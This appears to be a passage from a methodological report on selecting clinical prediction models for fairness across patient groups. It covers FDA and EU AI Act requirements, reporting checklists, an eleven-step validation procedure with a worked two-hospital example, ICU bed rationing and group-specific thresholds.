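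The FDA encourages companies to watch for changes in patients, prevalence and inputs after release, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through its 510(k) route. Companies can also get certain updates approved in advance under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A change control plan should include results by patient group, because recalibration had unpredictable effects on fairness in the surgical models that Davis and colleagues followed. In autumn 2026, the FDA was still gathering comments on how to evaluate and monitor generative AI devices (FDA, 2026).

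The EU's rules are binding, but most do not apply yet. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that these products include those covered by the medical device laws. Technical standards are meant to show companies how to comply, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

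Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and test data that represent the intended patients well enough, and must check those data for biases. Their technical documentation must describe the main design choices, the test results and what the system is designed to optimize. The instructions for use must also give performance for specific groups "when appropriate", a duty *One Size Fits None* compares to a medicine's package insert. The Act exempts AI built and used solely for research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also defines validation data as data for tuning, a usage the FDA asks companies to avoid, so a company selling in both markets needs to define "validation" each time it uses the word.

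### Reporting guidelines and the missing criterion

TRIPOD+AI, a voluntary 27-item checklist that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, covers studies of clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report how they tuned the model, which measures they used to compare models, how performance varied between hospitals, and results with confidence intervals for key subgroups. They also explain anything they did to make the model fairer. The STANDING Together recommendations, also voluntary and from 2024, concern health datasets. Dataset creators who follow them document who is included and who is missing, and developers name in advance the groups at risk of harm and compare the model's performance between those groups.

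None of these documents prescribes a selection criterion, though they call for related disclosures. The FDA asks for the metrics and results from tuning, the AI Act calls for a description of what the system optimizes, and TRIPOD+AI calls for the measures used to compare models. A developer who always picked the model with the best overall AUROC could comply with all of them. Xu and colleagues describe several selection rules but likewise leave developers to choose one based on the practical needs of each application.

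### A selection procedure

Each step below has support from the theory or experiments in earlier sections, but the sequence as a whole is untested.

1. Name the harm, then choose a measure that counts it. If the harm is a missed cancer and the threshold is already known, worst-group TPR counts it directly. If each hospital will set its own threshold, worst-group AUROC is more suitable because it does not depend on one.

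2. Set a minimum overall performance before seeing any results, so that a model can't win by being equally bad for everyone. This usually leaves plenty of candidates. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained models with 10,000 different settings on each of three non-medical datasets and found a wide spread of fairness at every level of performance.

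3. Fix the patient groups and the smallest group size that will count in the choice. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can look fair under one grouping and unfair under another, so a developer who draws the age bands afterwards can pick the flattering ones. A workable minimum is 100 diseased and 400 healthy patients per group at each validation hospital. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.80 then has a standard error of 0.028. The difference between two models has one of 0.018, if their AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8.

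4. Split the data by patient, keeping both eyes, all scans and all visits together, so that nobody appears in more than one split.

5. Keep whole hospitals for validation, in addition to those reserved for testing. Only a second hospital can show whether a model's advantage survives a change of patients, scanners and record-keeping. A developer with one hospital can hold out the latest years instead, which covers changes over time but not differences between places.

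6. Use cross-validation in the remaining hospitals to tune each candidate. In the five-fold version, the developer divides the patients into five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and rotates until every patient has a score from a model that did not train on them. If the smallest group has 100 diseased patients, all of them count towards the comparison, whereas a single 20% split would contain only 20. The standard error of the group's AUROC falls from about 0.063 to 0.028.

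7. Re-read a sample of the validation labels in every group, including patients recorded as healthy. The readers should not see the model's scores, and where possible they should use other evidence, such as a later CT scan or biopsy. Large error rates do occur: in German emergency records, a manual check for *One Size Fits None* found that about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong. With 100 labels per group and an error rate of 10%, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so a sample this small reveals only large differences.

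8. Compare the candidates with a paired patient bootstrap. On each draw of patients, score both models and subtract one worst-group AUROC from the other, so that the errors they share cancel. The standard deviation of this difference over 1,000 or more draws is the standard error of the lead. The worst-off group should be free to change from draw to draw and to differ between the models.

9. Treat models as tied if the lead is less than two standard errors, then decide by overall performance, calibration or simplicity. If those don't separate the models either, take the one with the better average result. Calling a tie prevents a chance lead of 0.005 from overriding a real difference in calibration.

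10. Set the threshold on separate patients from the hospital that will use the model, because the right threshold can differ widely between hospitals, as it did for the sepsis software. The patients should also be separate from those used for selection, whose results already flatter the winner, and their labels need the same check as in step 7, because biased labels can move a threshold a long way. Even with correct labels, a threshold set to catch 80% of 100 diseased patients will typically miss that target by about four points on new patients.

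11. Write down a forecast, then open the test split once. The FDA says that developers should not adjust a model in light of its test results. A developer whose model fails can build another, but needs new test patients for it.

Steps 5 and 6 allow some variations. With only three or four development hospitals, a developer can rotate them, training on all but one and validating on the one left out. For an unbiased estimate of how well the tuning process works, a developer can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire search inside each set of four parts and scores only its winner on the fifth. This estimate doesn't measure how good the final model is. Repeating cross-validation with new random divisions averages out lucky divisions and training runs, but it adds no patients, so it can't make up for a group that is too small.

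### Two models at two validation hospitals

Suppose a developer has narrowed its choice to two models, A and B. Both have an overall AUROC of 0.86 at each of two validation hospitals, above the agreed minimum of 0.84. The developer will choose between them by worst-group AUROC.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, worst-group AUROC | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Model B, worst-group AUROC | 0.82 | 0.80 |
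| B's lead | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Standard error of the lead | 0.012 | 0.015 |

At Hospital 1, B leads by 2.5 standard errors. At Hospital 2 the models are level, though the 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.03 to 0.03. The two leads differ by 0.03, with a standard error of √(0.012² + 0.015²) = 0.019. If B's true advantage were the same at both hospitals, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time, so we can't tell from these results whether it is the same.

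The developer can calculate the average lead under either assumption. If the true lead is the same at every hospital, the hospital with the more precise estimate should get more weight, and the average is 0.018 with a standard error of 0.009. If the true lead varies between hospitals, each gets about equal weight, and the average is 0.015. The variance of the two measured leads is 0.03²/2 = 0.00045, of which sampling error explains about 0.00018. The remaining 0.00027 corresponds to a standard deviation between hospitals of 0.016. Including this variation gives the average a standard error of 0.015.

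Under both assumptions, B's lead is less than two standard errors, so A and B are tied. Overall AUROC doesn't separate them. If calibration and simplicity don't either, the developer chooses B for its better average. This choice doesn't require a significant difference, because requiring one favors the default option, and there is no default here. If A were already in use, or clearly better calibrated, the developer should choose A.

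Now for the forecast. Say the test split comes from a third hospital, where the lead will again have a standard error of 0.015. If the true lead varies between hospitals, three sources of uncertainty add up:

√(0.015² + 0.016² + 0.015²) = 0.027

The forecast's uncertainty combines the error in the average, the variation between hospitals and the sampling error of the test. The forecast is that B will lead by 0.015, with a 95% range from about −0.04 to 0.07 and a 71% chance that B comes out ahead. If the true lead is the same everywhere, that chance is about 85%. Two hospitals are too few to estimate reliably how much hospitals vary, so the real range could be wider. For new patients from Hospital 1, the forecast lead would be higher, at about 0.025, because part of the larger lead there is probably real.

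The choice of B could still change before the test. If A led by more than 0.03 at a third validation hospital, the simple average would favour A. The label check could also show that the recorded diagnoses at Hospital 1 contain errors that B has learned to reproduce, and correcting them might erase B's lead.

Once the test split is open, the developer can no longer switch to A. If A leads there by 0.02, that is well within the forecast, and switching because of it would make the test split part of validation. A lead of more than 0.04 would be surprising and would suggest that hospitals differ more than the first two showed, which is a reason to collect data from more of them. The developer should withdraw B if its worst-group AUROC falls below a limit fixed in advance, say 0.75, regardless of A's score.

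### Diagnosis and scarce care

For diagnosis, worst-group performance is the natural criterion, since selecting for the smallest gap between groups risks levelling down. The choice is harder when a model is used to allocate a scarce resource. Suppose a hospital has 60 intensive care beds, and two equally large groups each contain 50 patients who would benefit from one.

| Model | First group, helped | Second group, helped | Beds with no benefit | Worst-group TPR | TPR gap |
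|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 27 | 25 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

If all three models wasted the same number of beds, one group could gain a bed only if the other lost one. Raising the worst group's TPR would then always shrink the gap, and the two criteria would rank the models identically. The rankings differ here only because the models waste different numbers of beds. Model 3 has the smallest gap, but it helps two fewer patients than Model 2 in the first group and no more in the second. So even for rationing, where Zong and colleagues would prioritize the gap, a developer needs to rule out models that another candidate dominates.

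Model 2 helps five more patients than Model 1 in the worse-off group and eight fewer in the other, so it helps three fewer in total. Choosing between them is an ethical decision that validation data cannot settle, and hospitals and patients have a better claim to make it than the developer.

Low demographic encoding is harder to defend for rationing. At its limit, it gives both groups the same share of beds whatever their needs. Suppose there are 60 beds, and 80 patients in the first group would benefit but only 20 in the second. Equal shares give each group 30 beds, so at least 10 go to people who gain nothing. For diagnosis, low encoding could still serve as a tie-breaker between accurate models, especially if the developer expects to move the model to a new hospital, but the evidence for that use is disputed.

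### Cost, missing attributes and small groups

Measuring fairness during tuning adds little expense, because it uses the same predictions as measuring accuracy. Cruz and colleagues searched for models to detect fraud in bank account applications. With the same amount of training as an ordinary search, they found models that scored 111% better on their fairness measure and 6% worse on performance. The expensive parts of the procedure are the extra hospitals, the label checks and the repeated training. Checking 100 positive and 100 negative labels in each of four groups takes 800 readings, and five-fold cross-validation repeated three times means training every candidate 15 times. A developer short of money should drop the repeats first and the second validation hospital last.

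Holding out hospitals also leaves less data for training, which may hurt small groups most. To reduce this problem, developers can retrain the selected model on data from all the development hospitals before the test, using the same settings. This produces a new model, though, so the validation results describe it only approximately.

A second difficulty is that many hospitals don't record the attributes needed to check fairness. EU data protection law treats race and ethnic origin as sensitive data, and the amended AI Act now lets developers process such data to detect and correct bias. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the conditions: the processing must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymized data must not suffice, and the developer must delete the data once the bias is corrected. Deletion makes monitoring harder, because a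 fairness gap can return years later, as it did in some of the surgical models, and the developer may then have to collect the data again.

Developers should also report results separately for patients with a missing attribute. In the German emergency data, the model recognized 86% of the most urgent cases overall but only 67% among patients with no recorded age. Excluding these patients from the analysis would have hidden one of the groups for which the model performed worst.

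Some groups will never have 100 diseased patients available. Developers can pool data from several hospitals, provided they compare the models within each hospital first and then average the differences. They can also merge groups if there is a medical reason to expect similar results. Otherwise, it is better to report the group's result with its wide interval and leave it out of the selection rule, because including it would mostly reward luck. Unfortunately, the patients with the least data then have the least influence on which model is chosen, and only collecting more data from them can change that.

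### Group-specific thresholds

A developer who finds a TPR gap at a shared threshold could close it by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose a model's TPR is 0.85 in one group and 0.75 in another. Lowering the second group's threshold might raise its TPR to 0.85 but also raise its FPR from 0.10 to 0.18. This isn't levelling down, because nobody in the first group is worse off, but healthy people in the second group would get more false alarms and perhaps more biopsies.

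Whether separate thresholds are fair depends largely on calibration. If a score of 0.12 means a 12% risk in both groups, separate thresholds will send one patient for a biopsy and not another with the same risk. If the model underestimates risk in the second group, a shared threshold treats equal risks unequally, and a lower threshold for that group corrects the error. Recalibrating the scores within each group would do the same and make the reason for the correction clearer. Both approaches can make the model less fair if they are based on too few patients. With 25 diseased patients, a group's threshold typically misses its target TPR by about eight percentage points, nearly as much as the gap it was meant to close.

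Separate thresholds also require the patient's attribute every time someone uses the model, a drawback that Cruz and colleagues raise. Age and sex are usually easy to obtain, but using race raises legal problems. The EU provision for detecting and correcting bias requires deleting the data afterwards, so it is a poor fit for a threshold that needs every future patient's race, and a hospital would probably need another legal basis. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes, and a race-specific threshold could face a legal challenge even if it were meant to help that group.

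Medicine also has a precedent for caution. In 2021, US kidney specialists recommended dropping a race adjustment from the standard formula for kidney function. The adjustment had made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their referral for a transplant. Setting a separate threshold for each hospital avoids most of these difficulties because it uses no patient attribute. However, it can narrow only a gap that comes from differences between hospitals, so a gap between patients at the same hospital will remain.
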